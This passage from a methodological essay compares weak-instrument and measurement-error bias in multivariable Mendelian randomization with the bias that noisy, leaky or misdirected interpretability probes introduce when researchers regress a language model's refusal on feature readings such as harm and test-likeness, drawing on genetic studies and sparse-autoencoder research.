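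Sanderson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the method gives consistent estimates even when the exposures contain measurement error, but Zhu and colleagues show that such error causes bias. Both can be true because a consistent estimate only has to approach the true value as the number of people grows without limit. Zhu and colleagues derive the bias as the number of variants grows while the noise in each slope remains. For probe readings, collecting more requests resembles adding variants rather than people.

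### Strong for each exposure, weak for telling them apart

Genetic variants are weak instruments for a single exposure if they barely predict it. When there are several exposures, the variants must also predict each one differently from the others. Sanderson and colleagues describe two ways this can fail with two exposures. The variants may affect only one exposure, which then affects the other, or they may affect both directly while the exposures are highly correlated. In either case, the F-statistic for each exposure can be large even though the instruments are weak when both exposures are analysed together.

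*Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (Patel, Lane and Burgess, 2024) makes a similar point about studies of drug targets, which often use variants from a single region of the genome. The main difficulty in these studies is finding variants that affect several related exposures in different proportions, rather than finding variants that predict those exposures.

The conditional F-statistic measures this second kind of strength. For body mass index, given alcohol intake, Sanderson and colleagues compute it as follows:

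1. Regress alcohol intake on all the variants and keep the predicted values.
2. Regress body mass index on those predicted values to get a slope d.
3. Subtract d times actual alcohol intake from body mass index, which leaves a residual for each person.
4. Regress the residuals on all the variants. The F-statistic of this last regression, after a correction for degrees of freedom, is the conditional F-statistic.

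If the variants affect both exposures in the same proportion, the subtraction removes everything the variants could predict, and the statistic falls to about 1. Zhu and colleagues also use residuals, but they describe subtracting d times predicted alcohol intake rather than actual intake. The variants can explain the same part of the residual in both versions, but the version with actual intake also contains the noise in alcohol intake, so the values can differ.

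Grant, Patel and Burgess (2026), in *Multivariable Mendelian Randomization With Weak Instruments*, word the definition differently, regressing the exposure of interest on the other exposures and then using the fitted values, not the residuals. This must be a slip, because with two exposures the fitted values for body mass index are alcohol intake on another scale, and the result would be the ordinary F-statistic for alcohol. Their next sentence describes the variation that the variants explain independently, which fits the residual definition, and they calculated their figures with an existing software package.

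*Testing and correcting for weak and pleiotropic instruments* (Sanderson, Spiller and Bowden, 2021) introduced a version for published slopes. This version regresses one exposure's slopes on those of the other exposures across the variants, then compares the size of the residuals with what sampling error alone would produce.

The following invented example uses that version. There are very many variants, and the true slopes average 10 for both exposures. Each estimated slope has a standard error of 1, and the errors are independent. In half of the variants, the true slope for body mass index is above 10 by some percentage and the true slope for alcohol is below 10 by the same percentage. In the other half, this is reversed. Only body mass index affects the outcome, with an effect of 1.

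| Departure of each slope from 10 | F-statistic, each exposure | Conditional F-statistic | Coefficient on body mass index | Coefficient on alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 101 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 102 | 3.0 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 105 | 9.4 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 201 | 201 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An F-statistic of 102 would normally count as excellent. If body mass index were the only exposure, it would imply an estimate about 1% too small. Adding alcohol to the model shifts a sixth of the effect to alcohol, which has no effect. The two coefficients add up to almost 1 in every row, so the slopes identify the combined effect well but provide very little information about how to divide it between the exposures.

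Conditional F-statistics can also be much lower than ordinary F-statistics in real studies. Sanderson and colleagues estimated the effects of education and cognitive ability on body mass index in 74,309 participants of UK Biobank, a large British health study, using one genetic score as the instrument for each exposure. The F-statistics were 195 for education and 310 for cognitive ability, but the conditional F-statistics were 36 and 37. These are still well above 10, but the standard errors of the effects were about two and a half to three times those from the separate analyses. Higher cognitive ability appeared to lower body mass index when analysed alone, but its coefficient in the joint analysis was positive, with a confidence interval that just reached zero. When the researchers split the participants into three groups, one for each exposure and one for the outcome, they found no direct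 effect of cognitive ability.

Grant and colleagues examined two measures of kidney function as possible causes of Alzheimer's disease. Both measures passed the conventional test, with F-statistics of 75.0 and 10.3, but their conditional F-statistics were 8.6 and 8.5, below the usual threshold of 10. No method found an effect of either measure, so the study's conclusions did not depend on this shortfall.

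In the 2021 paper, Sanderson and colleagues simulated two exposures with F-statistics of about 1,600 and 3,100 and conditional F-statistics just under 10. They also estimated the effects of 13 closely related measures of blood fats on age-related macular degeneration. The ordinary F-statistics for these measures were between 8.6 and 11.8, but the conditional ones were all below 0.7. One measure, the concentration of very small particles of very-low-density lipoprotein, had a coefficient of 4.87 with a standard error of 1.67. When they kept only four of the 13 measures, this coefficient became −0.78, with a standard error of 0.96.

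They take such changes as a sign that weak instruments can bias estimates away from zero. That is plausible, but removing nine exposures also changes what the remaining coefficients mean, and it can leave pathways from the variants to the disease outside the model. Some of the conditional F-statistics were as low as 0.001, which is odd because pure noise should give about 1. The researchers had to take the correlations between the measures from a different study, and a poor match between that study and their own data may explain the low values.

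Some of the weakness comes from how variants are selected. Researchers usually include a variant if it predicts any one of the exposures, so many of the variants predict a given exposure poorly. Instruments can still be strong when the exposures are related. Patel and colleagues obtained conditional F-statistics of 73 and 113 for two correlated measures of blood pressure in 367,283 people.

### One sample, two samples and partial overlap

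With a single exposure, the direction of the bias depends on whether the exposure associations and the outcome associations come from the same people. Inheritance is random, but in any finite sample some variants will by chance be more common among people who, for example, exercise little. In a one-sample study, this chance imbalance affects both sets of associations, which reintroduces some confounding and moves the estimate toward the one an ordinary regression would give. In a two-sample study, the imbalances in one sample do not recur in the other, so they act as noise and move the estimate toward zero.

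Many genetic consortia share participants, so actual studies often fall in between. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* explains that where samples overlap, an overestimated association with the exposure tends to come with an overestimated association with the outcome, if exposure and outcome are positively correlated. Lorincz-Comi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MRBEE*, give a formula for the result. With one exposure it can be written as

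bias ≈ (o × r − θ) / F

where o is the share of the outcome sample that also belongs to the exposure sample, r is the slope from an ordinary regression of outcome on exposure, and θ is the true effect. Take the earlier invented figures for body mass index and blood pressure, a true effect of 0.8 and an ordinary regression slope of 1.5, and let F be 10. Without overlap the estimate averages 0.72. If the whole outcome sample belongs to the exposure sample, it averages 0.87. At an overlap of 53% the two biases cancel.

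With several exposures, the bias no longer follows this simple pattern. Sanderson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the direction of the bias for each exposure is "not clear", and Grant and colleagues state that it can be in any direction even with two separate samples. For example, the invented table assumes separate samples, and the estimate for alcohol still moves away from zero.

Patel and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated two separate samples of 5,000 people, with one exposure that had an effect of 1 and another that had none. When the instruments were weak, the estimate was too low for the real cause and too high for the inert exposure. An ordinary regression on the exposures would have erred in the same directions, but in this design that is a coincidence, because chance correlations with the confounders in one sample do not carry over to the other.

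Sample overlap can reverse these errors. In the row of the invented table with a conditional F-statistic of 3.0, separate samples give coefficients of 0.83 for body mass index and 0.16 for alcohol. Suppose that confounding raises the ordinary regression coefficient on body mass index from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the one on alcohol at 0, and that the two exposures are uncorrelated among people. If all the outcome data come from the exposure sample, the coefficients become 1.08 and −0.08, so alcohol, which has no effect, appears protective instead of harmful.

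In simulations with about 30,000 people, Lorincz-Comi and colleagues found that sample overlap could also push the false positive rate for a single exposure close to 100%. Adding variants made the bias worse because the additional ones were weaker on average.

*Unbiased estimation and asymptotically valid inference in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2023) attributes the size of the bias to weak instruments and its direction to sample overlap. The explanation of direction is incomplete for several exposures, because the direction can vary without any overlap. In a revised version, Lorincz-Comi and colleagues write that the bias always shrinks estimates toward zero when the samples are independent. This is true for one exposure, but with several it cannot hold for each coefficient separately.

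The samples used for the different exposures may overlap as well. Researchers often measure all the exposures in the same people, and the errors in g₁ and g₂ are then correlated whenever the exposures are. This correlation changes the bias, as it does for probes that share errors, and it also changes the conditional F-statistic. In one of the 2021 simulations by Sanderson and colleagues, the average conditional F-statistic was 9.1 when they allowed for the correlation and 0.45 when they assumed it was zero. Published genetic results do not normally include the correlation between the errors. Researchers can approximate it from the correlation between the exposures, or avoid it by using a separate sample for each exposure, which is seldom practical.

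### Simulations with a known answer

The most detailed study of noisily measured exposures is by Zhu and colleagues. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the shares of noise in the two sets of estimated slopes, and let ρ* be the correlation between the sets. If the sets have equal variance, their formula is

bias in b₁ = −(λ₁θ₁ − ρ*λ₂θ₂) / (1 − ρ*²)

and the formula for b₂ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. This is the two-feature result of the previous section in different symbols.

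They tested the formula on simulated data with 20,000 people and 40 variants, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The exposure slopes came from one sample and the outcome slopes from another. They varied the effect of exposure 1 on exposure 2 from 0 to 0.6, which sets the approximate correlation between the genetic effects. They also added random error to exposure 1, with a variance between 0 and 4.

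In both scenarios, exposure 1 is measured with error and exposure 2 is not. In Scenario 1, exposure 1 has an effect of 0.2 on the outcome and exposure 2 has no effect. Scenario 2 swaps these effects. The table shows the results at a correlation of 0.6. A sound test would give false positives about 5% of the time.

| Error variance, exposure 1 | F-statistic, exposure 1 | Conditional F-statistic, exposure 1 | Scenario 1: false positives for exposure 2 | Scenario 2: false positives for exposure 1 |
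|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 142 | 5.8 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 72 | 3.4 | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 48 | 2.6 | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 29 | 1.9 | 20.7% | 4.1% |

At the highest noise level in Scenario 1, the analysis detects the real cause in 23.5% of repetitions, down from 41.8% without noise. It falsely detects the inert exposure almost as often, in 20.7% of repetitions. The settings imply average estimates of roughly 0.11 for the real cause and 0.06 for the inert exposure.

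Zhu and colleagues conclude that measurement error can affect conclusions at relatively modest levels, but their table supports a milder claim. At an error variance of 4, about three quarters of the variation in the recorded exposure is error. At an error variance of 1, the share is a little under half, and the false positive rate is only 6.8%. The bias is already present at that point, but the estimates are too imprecise for it to produce many significant results. A larger outcome sample would make the estimates more precise and so produce more false positives, whereas a larger exposure sample would reduce the bias.

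False positives also increased when exposure 1 had no effect on exposure 2, from 5.4% without noise to 12.8% at the highest noise level, probably because every simulated variant raised both exposures. In the formula, an effect can only move between exposures if the two sets of slopes are correlated. Because the regression has no intercept, this correlation is measured from zero rather than from their means, so slopes that are all positive are correlated in this sense even if they vary independently. The conditional F-statistic reflects this. Without any measurement error, it was 17 for exposure 1, while the ordinary F-statistic was 142.

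Scenario 2 has the same ordinary and conditional F-statistics as Scenario 1, because these depend only on the variants and the exposures. Yet Scenario 2 has no bias, because only the inert exposure is noisy. The analysis detected the real cause more often as the inert exposure became noisier, from 76.5% of repetitions without noise to 91.7% at the highest level. So a low conditional F-statistic shows that bias is possible, but whether it occurs depends on the true effects, which the researchers are trying to estimate.

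In Scenario 3 both exposures have an effect of 0.2, and exposure 2 has an error variance of 1. By the formula, when exposure 1 is free of error, its estimate is too high and the estimate for exposure 2 is too low. These biases reverse direction as exposure 1 becomes noisier than exposure 2. Zhu and colleagues contradict themselves in describing this, because they say the directions reverse and then repeat the original ones, but their results agree with the formula. At a correlation of 0.6, the detection rate for exposure 1 fell from 50.8% to 34.9% as its noise increased, while the rate for exposure 2 rose from 70.5% to 98.1%. A researcher with these data would think exposure 2 was the better established cause, although the two effects are equal.

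Many Mendelian randomization studies look at whether a person has a disease, and the formula is not exact for such yes-or-no outcomes. Zhu and colleagues repeated the simulations with a disease affecting about 5% of people and report broadly similar patterns. However, false positives were much rarer. In Scenario 1, at the highest correlation and noise level, the rate was 6.0%, but the analysis also detected the real cause in only 6.5% of repetitions.

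### What a conditional F-statistic above 10 guarantees

Patel and colleagues looked at the 50 most cited articles with "multivariable Mendelian randomization" in the title or abstract. At least 30 mentioned F-statistics, at least 20 the threshold of 10, and at least 19 conditional F-statistics. The threshold is therefore well known, but meeting it guarantees less than many readers may assume.

In their 2021 paper, Sanderson and colleagues explain that passing the threshold is evidence that the model's overall bias is less than 10% of the bias in an ordinary regression on the same exposures. The bias in a single coefficient can be a larger percentage, and it can go in the opposite direction. A threshold of 10 is also slightly too lenient. With 25 variants, the exact threshold is 11.4, and holding the relative bias to 5% would require 21.4.

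Publishing only results that pass the threshold can make the confidence intervals even less reliable. Patel and colleagues simulated studies in which the smaller of the two conditional F-statistics averaged about 6. The 95% confidence intervals from the weighted regression contained the true effect in nearly 90% of all the studies, but in fewer than 40% of those where both conditional F-statistics reached 10. The likely reason is that studies with weak instruments pass mostly by luck, when sampling error exaggerates how differently the variants affect the two exposures.

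Dropping individual weak variants carries a similar risk, because the variants that are kept tend to have overestimated associations. When conditional F-statistics are low, Patel and colleagues recommend reporting the results with confidence intervals that remain valid when instruments are weak.

### Body shape, education and heart disease

Zhu and colleagues also applied their analysis to real data, using a maximum likelihood estimator, one of several methods that allow for noise in the exposure slopes. They first asked whether body mass index and waist-to-hip ratio each affect the risk of coronary heart disease. In separate analyses both did, with log odds ratios per standard deviation of 0.405 for body mass index and 0.450 for waist-to-hip ratio. The joint estimates, with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows.

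| Exposure | Weighted regression | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.125 (−0.022 to 0.271) | 0.035 (−0.115 to 0.186) |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | 0.564 (0.306 to 0.821) | 0.762 (0.484 to 1.040) |

The correction moves the estimates in the directions one would expect if waist-to-hip ratio were a noisily measured cause and body mass index a precisely measured exposure with no direct effect. The uncorrected regression would then have assigned some of the effect of waist-to-hip ratio to body mass index, as it did to the inert exposure in Scenario 1. The difference in measurement error is plausible, since waist and hip measurements are more prone to error than height and weight measurements.

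Zhu and colleagues write in their summary that measurement error leads to an overestimate for body mass index and an underestimate for waist-to-hip ratio. Their data are compatible with this, but the evidence is fairly weak. Both corrected estimates lie inside the uncorrected intervals, and with or without the correction, the practical conclusion is that waist-to-hip ratio has a clear effect and body mass index has no clear direct effect. The estimate for body mass index falls in the joint analysis, but Zhu and colleagues mention that this could also be because waist-to-hip ratio mediates part of the effect of body mass index, or because some of the variants affect heart disease by routes outside the model.

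The second application concerns mediation. People with more education have less heart disease, and part of the reason may be that they weigh less, smoke less and have lower blood pressure. To estimate the share of education's effect that passes through these mediators, researchers divide its direct effect by its total effect and subtract the result from 1. Noise in a mediator makes this estimate too small, because the regression counts part of the effect that passes through the mediator as a direct effect of education. In simulations, the uncorrected estimate fell steadily as the mediator became noisier.

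In the real data, the correction changed the estimated total effect of education from −0.481 to −0.493 and the direct effect from −0.218 to −0.165. The mediated share rose from 54.8% to 66.4%, almost entirely because of the change in the direct effect. This increase of about 12 percentage points is small compared with the width of the 95% confidence intervals, which ran from 25.1% to 84.5% before the correction and from 35.1% to 97.7% after it. The intervals may be somewhat wider than necessary, because Zhu and colleagues treated the estimates of the total and direct effects as uncorrelated.

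## What the errors in a probe reading consist of

Epidemiologists can calculate roughly how much noise their estimated slopes contain, but the error in a probe reading has several sources, and some don't behave like random noise. In the refusal example, random noise in the harm reading gave test-likeness a spurious positive coefficient. Other errors in the same reading can make that coefficient negative or leave it at zero. A researcher also has to decide what the reading should have been before estimating how large the error is.

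### What counts as the true value

Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A clinic may record it badly, but everyone agrees on what the correct number would have been. Harmfulness has no such formula. When someone trains a probe for "the request is harmful", the true value x could be any of these:

- the label that human raters give the request
- a quantity that the network itself computes and that its later layers use, if there is one
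- a variable in a causal model that the researcher has drawn up, such as "a full answer would help someone injure other people"

The label that raters give a request can differ from the quantity inside the network that drives refusal. For example, a security engineer might ask how to break into a server that their own company runs. Raters who read the whole request label it harmless, but its wording resembles an attack, so the internal quantity is high and the model refuses. A probe that returns a high reading here has a large error relative to the label and almost none relative to the internal quantity.

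The true effect θ also depends on this choice. In the case of harm and refusal, θ shows whether the model refuses what people consider harmful if harm is defined by human labels, and how strongly the network's own quantity drives refusal if harm is defined by that quantity. Both are worth knowing, but they differ, and the same reading has a different error under each definition.

A causal model has to name its variables, but causal inference has no procedure for choosing them. "Harmful" could mean "would help someone injure other people" or "violates the developer's policy", and the second may well be more strongly correlated with test-likeness, because people often write safety tests from a policy document. A regression runs equally well with either definition. The best a researcher can do is write the definition down, check by hand that a sample of labelled requests fits it, and publish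 both.

The effect of body mass index also depends on what changes it, because people lose weight through both exercise and illness, and these presumably have different consequences. But epidemiologists at least know which quantity they have measured with error.

### Accurate readings from untrained networks

A probe can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing about the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard interpretability methods produce plausible findings from networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions they tested.

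One experiment in the paper uses BERT, an early language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a probe at every layer to tell positive from negative reviews. They repeated this with 100 copies of the model whose weights were replaced with random numbers. The trained model's probes did much better than guessing at every layer. None did significantly better, in the statistical sense, than the probes on the random copies, although the gap widened in the later layers.

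Random layers probably scramble the vectors for the words without erasing which words occurred, so a probe can still learn that sentences containing certain words tend to be negative. The probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that trained BERT represents sentiment, though it may do so.

The results were more mixed in a second experiment, where the researchers trained probes to read the part of speech of each word. Only the middle layers of the trained model did better than the random copies. In a third experiment, they used a small model called Pythia-160m and tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network.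 The model therefore does compute something about location, but a large part of what the probe reads was already in the word vectors.

Such a reading could mislead attribution. A random network's outputs, like its sentiment reading, depend on the words in the sentence, so the two can be correlated. A regression of the outputs on the reading could then return a sizeable coefficient for sentiment, even though the network has never learned to represent it. The reading would be fairly accurate relative to human labels, but its error relative to the network's own sentiment quantity is undefined because no such quantity exists.

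The paper sorts failures of interpretability into four kinds, each of which has a counterpart in probe readings:

- Estimation error. The probe's weights differ from those that unlimited training data would give.
- Misspecification. No weighted sum of activations matches the feature well, as with the probes for black and white Othello pieces.
- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well.
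- A mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the researcher claims, such as reporting that a feature is readable as evidence that the network computes it.

The formulas for measurement error deal with estimation error. They assume that a true value exists and that the claim is about that value, so they can't help when the claim is about something else or when several explanations fit equally well.

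The paper's example of non-identifiability is a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Disabling either node alone leaves the output unchanged, because the other is enough. A and B are also equal on every input, so a regression cannot divide the effect between them, however exact the readings. Forcing either node to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both nodes matter. The right intervention is obvious in this network, but finding it in a large model with redundant pathways is an open problem.

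From here on, assume that the researcher has settled on a target and that the activations contain it.

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Part of the error in a probe reading comes from the wording of the request and the token at which the probe reads. Ten paraphrases of one request will give somewhat different harm readings. If these differences are independent of one another, have a variance of 0.5 and do not affect refusal, averaging the ten readings lowers the error variance to 0.05. In the example where the features have a correlation of 0.8, this raises the coefficient for harm from 0.419 to 0.878 and lowers the coefficient for test-likeness from 0.465 to 0.098. Running the identical prompt ten times would not reduce this error, because it produces the same activations each time.

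Error in the probe's direction is harder to remove. Let w be the correct weights for harm, ŵ the weights the training produced, and d the difference between them. The error on a request is then

u = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + …

The same d applies to every request, but a plot of these errors would look like random scatter because the activations differ. Averaging over paraphrases removes only the part of u that depends on wording. If the probe gives too much weight to mentions of weapons, every paraphrase of a question about a hunting rifle gets too high a reading.

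Genetic associations do not have this problem in the same form, because sampling error affects each variant's slope separately, whereas a probe has a single d that enters every row of the regression. A second study that uses the same probe on new requests from the same source will therefore reproduce the bias, which could easily be mistaken for a successful replication. The usual confidence interval covers only the sampling of requests, not the uncertainty about d. Retraining the probe on new labelled texts changes d, and the coefficients change with it. This is probably part of why rewording the prompts used to find an evaluation-awareness direction could reverse the apparent relation between a model's size and its score.

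Some of d comes from having few labelled examples. Feng and colleagues built their evaluation-awareness direction from 280 pairs of answers. An activation has several thousand coordinates, so in general infinitely many directions separate 280 pairs perfectly. These directions classify the training pairs identically but can give different readings on any new text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this underspecification, and the usual remedies are more labels or a restriction on the weights.

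More labels do not help separate two features that always occur together in the training texts. If every harmful request in the training set looks like a test and no harmless request does, the direction for harm, the direction for test-likeness and any average of the two fit the labels equally well. Separating them requires texts in which one feature occurs without the other.

### A formula for linear readings

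When the readings are weighted sums of activations, a short calculation gives the bias from any direction error. Let x = Wh and x* = Ŵh, where h holds the activations, W the correct weights and Ŵ the trained weights, with one row per feature. C is the covariance matrix of the activations, a prime (′) denotes a transpose, and all variables have a mean of zero. Behaviour is y = θ′x + e, where e is unrelated to the activations.

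1. The covariances among the readings are ŴCŴ′.
2. Behaviour equals θ′Wh + e, so its covariances with the readings are ŴCW′θ.
3. The regression coefficients b have to satisfy ŴCŴ′b = ŴCW′θ.

Solving for b gives

b = (ŴCŴ′)⁻¹ŴCW′θ

With correct weights, Ŵ equals W and b equals θ. If we write Ŵ as W + Δ, each row of Δ is the direction error d of one probe, and the covariances between readings and true features are S + ΔCW′, where S is still the covariance table of the true features. The earlier formula for classical error applies only when ΔCW′ is zero, which means that no probe's error is correlated with any of the features, and probe training does not guarantee this.

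Regressing a linear error on the true features splits it into two parts. The part that the features predict is leakage, which carries one feature into the reading of another or rescales a feature's own reading. The rest is uncorrelated with the features, and the bias it causes depends on whether it also affects behaviour. If it does, e is correlated with the activations, and g, the full set of weights with which behaviour depends on the activation, has to replace W′θ in the formula.

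The table compares these errors in the harm reading. Both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the test-likeness reading is exact. Only harm drives refusal, so θ = (1, 0).

| Error in the harm reading | Correlation of the reading with true harm | Coefficient on harm | Coefficient on test-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Unrelated noise with variance 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.419 | 0.465 |
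| Leakage: half of test-likeness added | 0.98 | 1.000 | −0.500 |
| Variance of 0.5 from a component that also raises refusal | 0.82 | 1.241 | −0.193 |

The noise row is the case from the earlier section. The other two have the opposite sign on test-likeness, for different reasons.

### Leakage from a neighbouring feature

With leakage, the reading is x₁* = x₁ + 0.5x₂. Rearranging gives x₁ = x₁* − 0.5x₂, and since refusal depends only on x₁, the regression returns a coefficient of 1 on the harm reading and −0.5 on test-likeness. If two requests have the same harm reading but one looks more like a test, more of that request's reading comes from test-likeness and less from harm, so the model refuses it less. A researcher could conclude that looking like a test makes the model less likely to refuse, although test-likeness has no effect on refusal.

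The leaky probe would pass most quality checks. Its correlation with true harm is 0.98, compared with 0.82 for the noisy probe, but it produces a slightly larger false coefficient. The error would not show up in the regression's fit either, because the two readings together still determine both features, so the regression fits the data as well as it would with exact readings.

This calculation does not depend on the correlation between the features. If the trained weights are mixtures of the correct ones, so that Ŵ = MW for some invertible matrix M, the covariances cancel and the formula reduces to b = (M′)⁻¹θ. Leakage therefore moves an effect from one feature to another even when the two are uncorrelated, whereas noise does so only when they are correlated. Selecting requests to make the two features uncorrelated would not remove the false −0.5.

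Leakage, like noise, causes bias when it is in the reading of the feature that has the effect. If half of harm instead leaks into the test-likeness reading and the harm reading is exact, the coefficients are still correct, at (1, 0).

Noise and leakage can partly cancel. When the harm reading has both noise of 0.5 and leakage of 0.5, the coefficients are (0.419, 0.256), so the false effect is smaller than with noise alone.

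Ordinary probe training can bring this cancellation about. Zhou and Gerych pointed out that a probe will use a neighbouring concept if that helps to predict the label. Suppose that at the token where the probe reads, the activation contains harm only in a noisy form, x₁ + u, where u has variance 0.5, together with an exact copy of test-likeness. A least-squares fit to harm labels then gives the best linear guess at harm, which is

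x₁* = 0.419(x₁ + u) + 0.465x₂

This reading contains a lot of test-likeness. If refusal depends on true harm, perhaps through activations at other tokens, regressing refusal on this reading and test-likeness gives the correct coefficients, 1 for the reading and 0 for test-likeness, because the leakage is just large enough to cancel the effect of the noise.

This works only if the requests resemble the texts used to train the probe. Suppose the researcher trained the probe on a safety benchmark, where the correlation between harm and test-likeness is 0.8, and applies it to everyday requests, where the correlation is 0.3. The probe still adds the amount of test-likeness that suited the benchmark, and the coefficients become (1.54, −0.61). Lower correlation between features normally helps a joint regression, but here it makes the result worse because the researcher changed the requests without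 changing the probe.

### Errors that also affect behaviour

In the last row of the table, the harm reading also picks up another variable, z, that affects refusal. This could be graphic language, which might raise the harm reading and might also make the model refuse regardless of harm. z has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with either feature. The reading is x₁* = x₁ + 0.707z, where 0.707 ≈ √0.5, and refusal is x₁ + z plus unrelated noise.

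The harm coefficient of 1.241 is too high because the regression attributes part of the effect of graphic language to harm. We can rewrite refusal as x₁* + 0.293z. Among requests with the same harm reading, those that look more like tests tend to be more harmful, so less of their reading comes from graphic language and their z is lower on average. The model therefore refuses them slightly less than the reading predicts, which makes the coefficient on test-likeness negative.

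The result changes with the strength and sign of z's effect on refusal, even though the probe, the features and the size of the error stay the same.

| Effect of z on refusal | Coefficient on harm | Coefficient on test-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.404 | 1.123 |
| 0 | 0.419 | 0.465 |
| 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 1.241 | −0.193 |

At −1, harm appears to prevent refusal when it really causes it, and the inert feature appears to have a larger effect than harm really does. At 0.707, the coefficients are exactly right, because refusal then depends on x₁ + 0.707z, which is what the probe reads. The size of the error, and whether there is one, depends on what the probe is meant to measure. Someone who takes human labels as the truth would call 0.707z an error, but if the aim is to learn what drives refusal, one could reasonably say that the probe had found the network's own version of harm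 and that the labels were off.

Sample overlap in genetics has a similar effect because it also correlates the errors in the supposed causes with errors in the outcome. In the earlier invented example, full overlap changed the estimate for the real cause from too low to too high and the estimate for the inert exposure from positive to negative, as the shared component does here.

Geneticists can use separate samples or larger ones. Separate samples don't carry over directly to probes, because the model's refusal comes from the same computation that the probe reads. Larger samples don't either, because if the probe's direction includes graphic language, it does so on every request. Reading at a token that the model has generated may make the problem worse, because if the model happens to write a sentence about being tested, that sentence changes both the later activations and the later decision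 to refuse.

There is no obvious reason to expect this kind of error to be rare. Because activations pass information to later layers, much of what a misdirected probe picks up by accident probably has some influence on the model's behaviour.

### Do learned features mix correlated ones?

The leakage in these examples is an assumption. Some of the most direct evidence of leakage comes from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers often treat its strength on a given token as a feature reading.

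Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, tested what happens when the dictionary has fewer entries than there are features. In their simplest simulation, activations contain two features with perpendicular directions, and the autoencoder has a single latent. The first feature is present 25% of the time. They varied when the second one appears:

- When the features were independent, the latent matched the first feature and contained none of the second.
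- When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, in 20% of those cases, the latent included some of the second, about a quarter as much as of the first.
- When the second feature appeared in 20% of cases with the first and 10% of cases without it, the latent again mixed the two, unless the penalty on latent activity was high.
- When these two percentages were reversed, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature, and raising the penalty did not help.

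With one latent per feature, the autoencoder learned both features correctly in the two cases where they were merely correlated.

Training favours this mixing because it lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose the second feature appears only with the first, in 20% of cases, and the latent always responds with the same strength. If the latent's direction is the first feature alone, it misses the second whenever it appears, and the average squared error is 0.20. Adding 0.2 of the second feature to the direction leaves some error in every case but lowers the average to 0.16.

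Chanin and colleagues looked for this in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They trained autoencoders on the model, added 64 latents to each one, continued the training, and measured how far the old latents shifted along the directions of the new ones. An old latent that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They subtracted the shift along random directions as a baseline. The resulting score was highest in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer and stayed above zero at every size they tried, from 128 to 65,536.

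In one case they added a single latent, which came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets. The simulation would predict this kind of overlap.

The scores are weaker evidence than the simulations. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because two trained dictionaries probably differ mostly along directions in which the activations vary, and new latents lie along such directions too. Some of the positive score could therefore come from ordinary drift during training. Chanin and colleagues also tested only small models. Still, the much higher scores in small dictionaries fit their explanation.

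A large dictionary does not solve the problem if the autoencoder is allowed to use too few latents at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) simulated five features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. The first feature was correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. An autoencoder allowed two latents on average recovered all five features. Another started from the correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 latents on average. It moved away from that solution, and its latents for the other four features each took in some of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents took in a negative amount of it.

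In a larger simulation with 50 features, with 11 present on average, they allowed the autoencoder only five latents, and every latent became a mixture. The trained dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction error would discard the correct one. Allowing 18 latents also produced mixtures, but many latents stayed correct.

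Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have no correct dictionary to compare with for real models, so they use the average similarity between latent directions. In the simulations, this similarity was lowest when the number of latents allowed per token was correct. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply below about 200 latents per token, and latents predicted labels best at around 200. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100. The argument depends on the model's real features having nearly perpendicular directions. They acknowledge that their measure is better at ruling out settings that are far too low than at finding the best one.

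These results give leakage a likely sign. The latents absorb a positive amount of a positively correlated feature and a negative amount of a negatively correlated one. In a joint regression, leakage of that sign pushes the false coefficient in the opposite direction from noise. Suppose that behaviour depends on one of the four features in the five-feature simulation, and that the latent for the shared feature is accurate. The shared feature would then get a false coefficient with the opposite sign to the real effect. (Latents have a threshold below which they read zero, so the linear formula is only an approximation for them.)

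When the dictionary is too small, an absorbed feature may have no latent of its own. A regression on the latents alone then omits that feature and attributes its effects to the latent that absorbed it.

Supervised probes learn from labels rather than by reconstructing activations, so these experiments do not measure how much they leak. But in both methods, training favours a mixture whenever it lowers the error, whether or not it matches a single feature.

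### What the findings on single neurons cover

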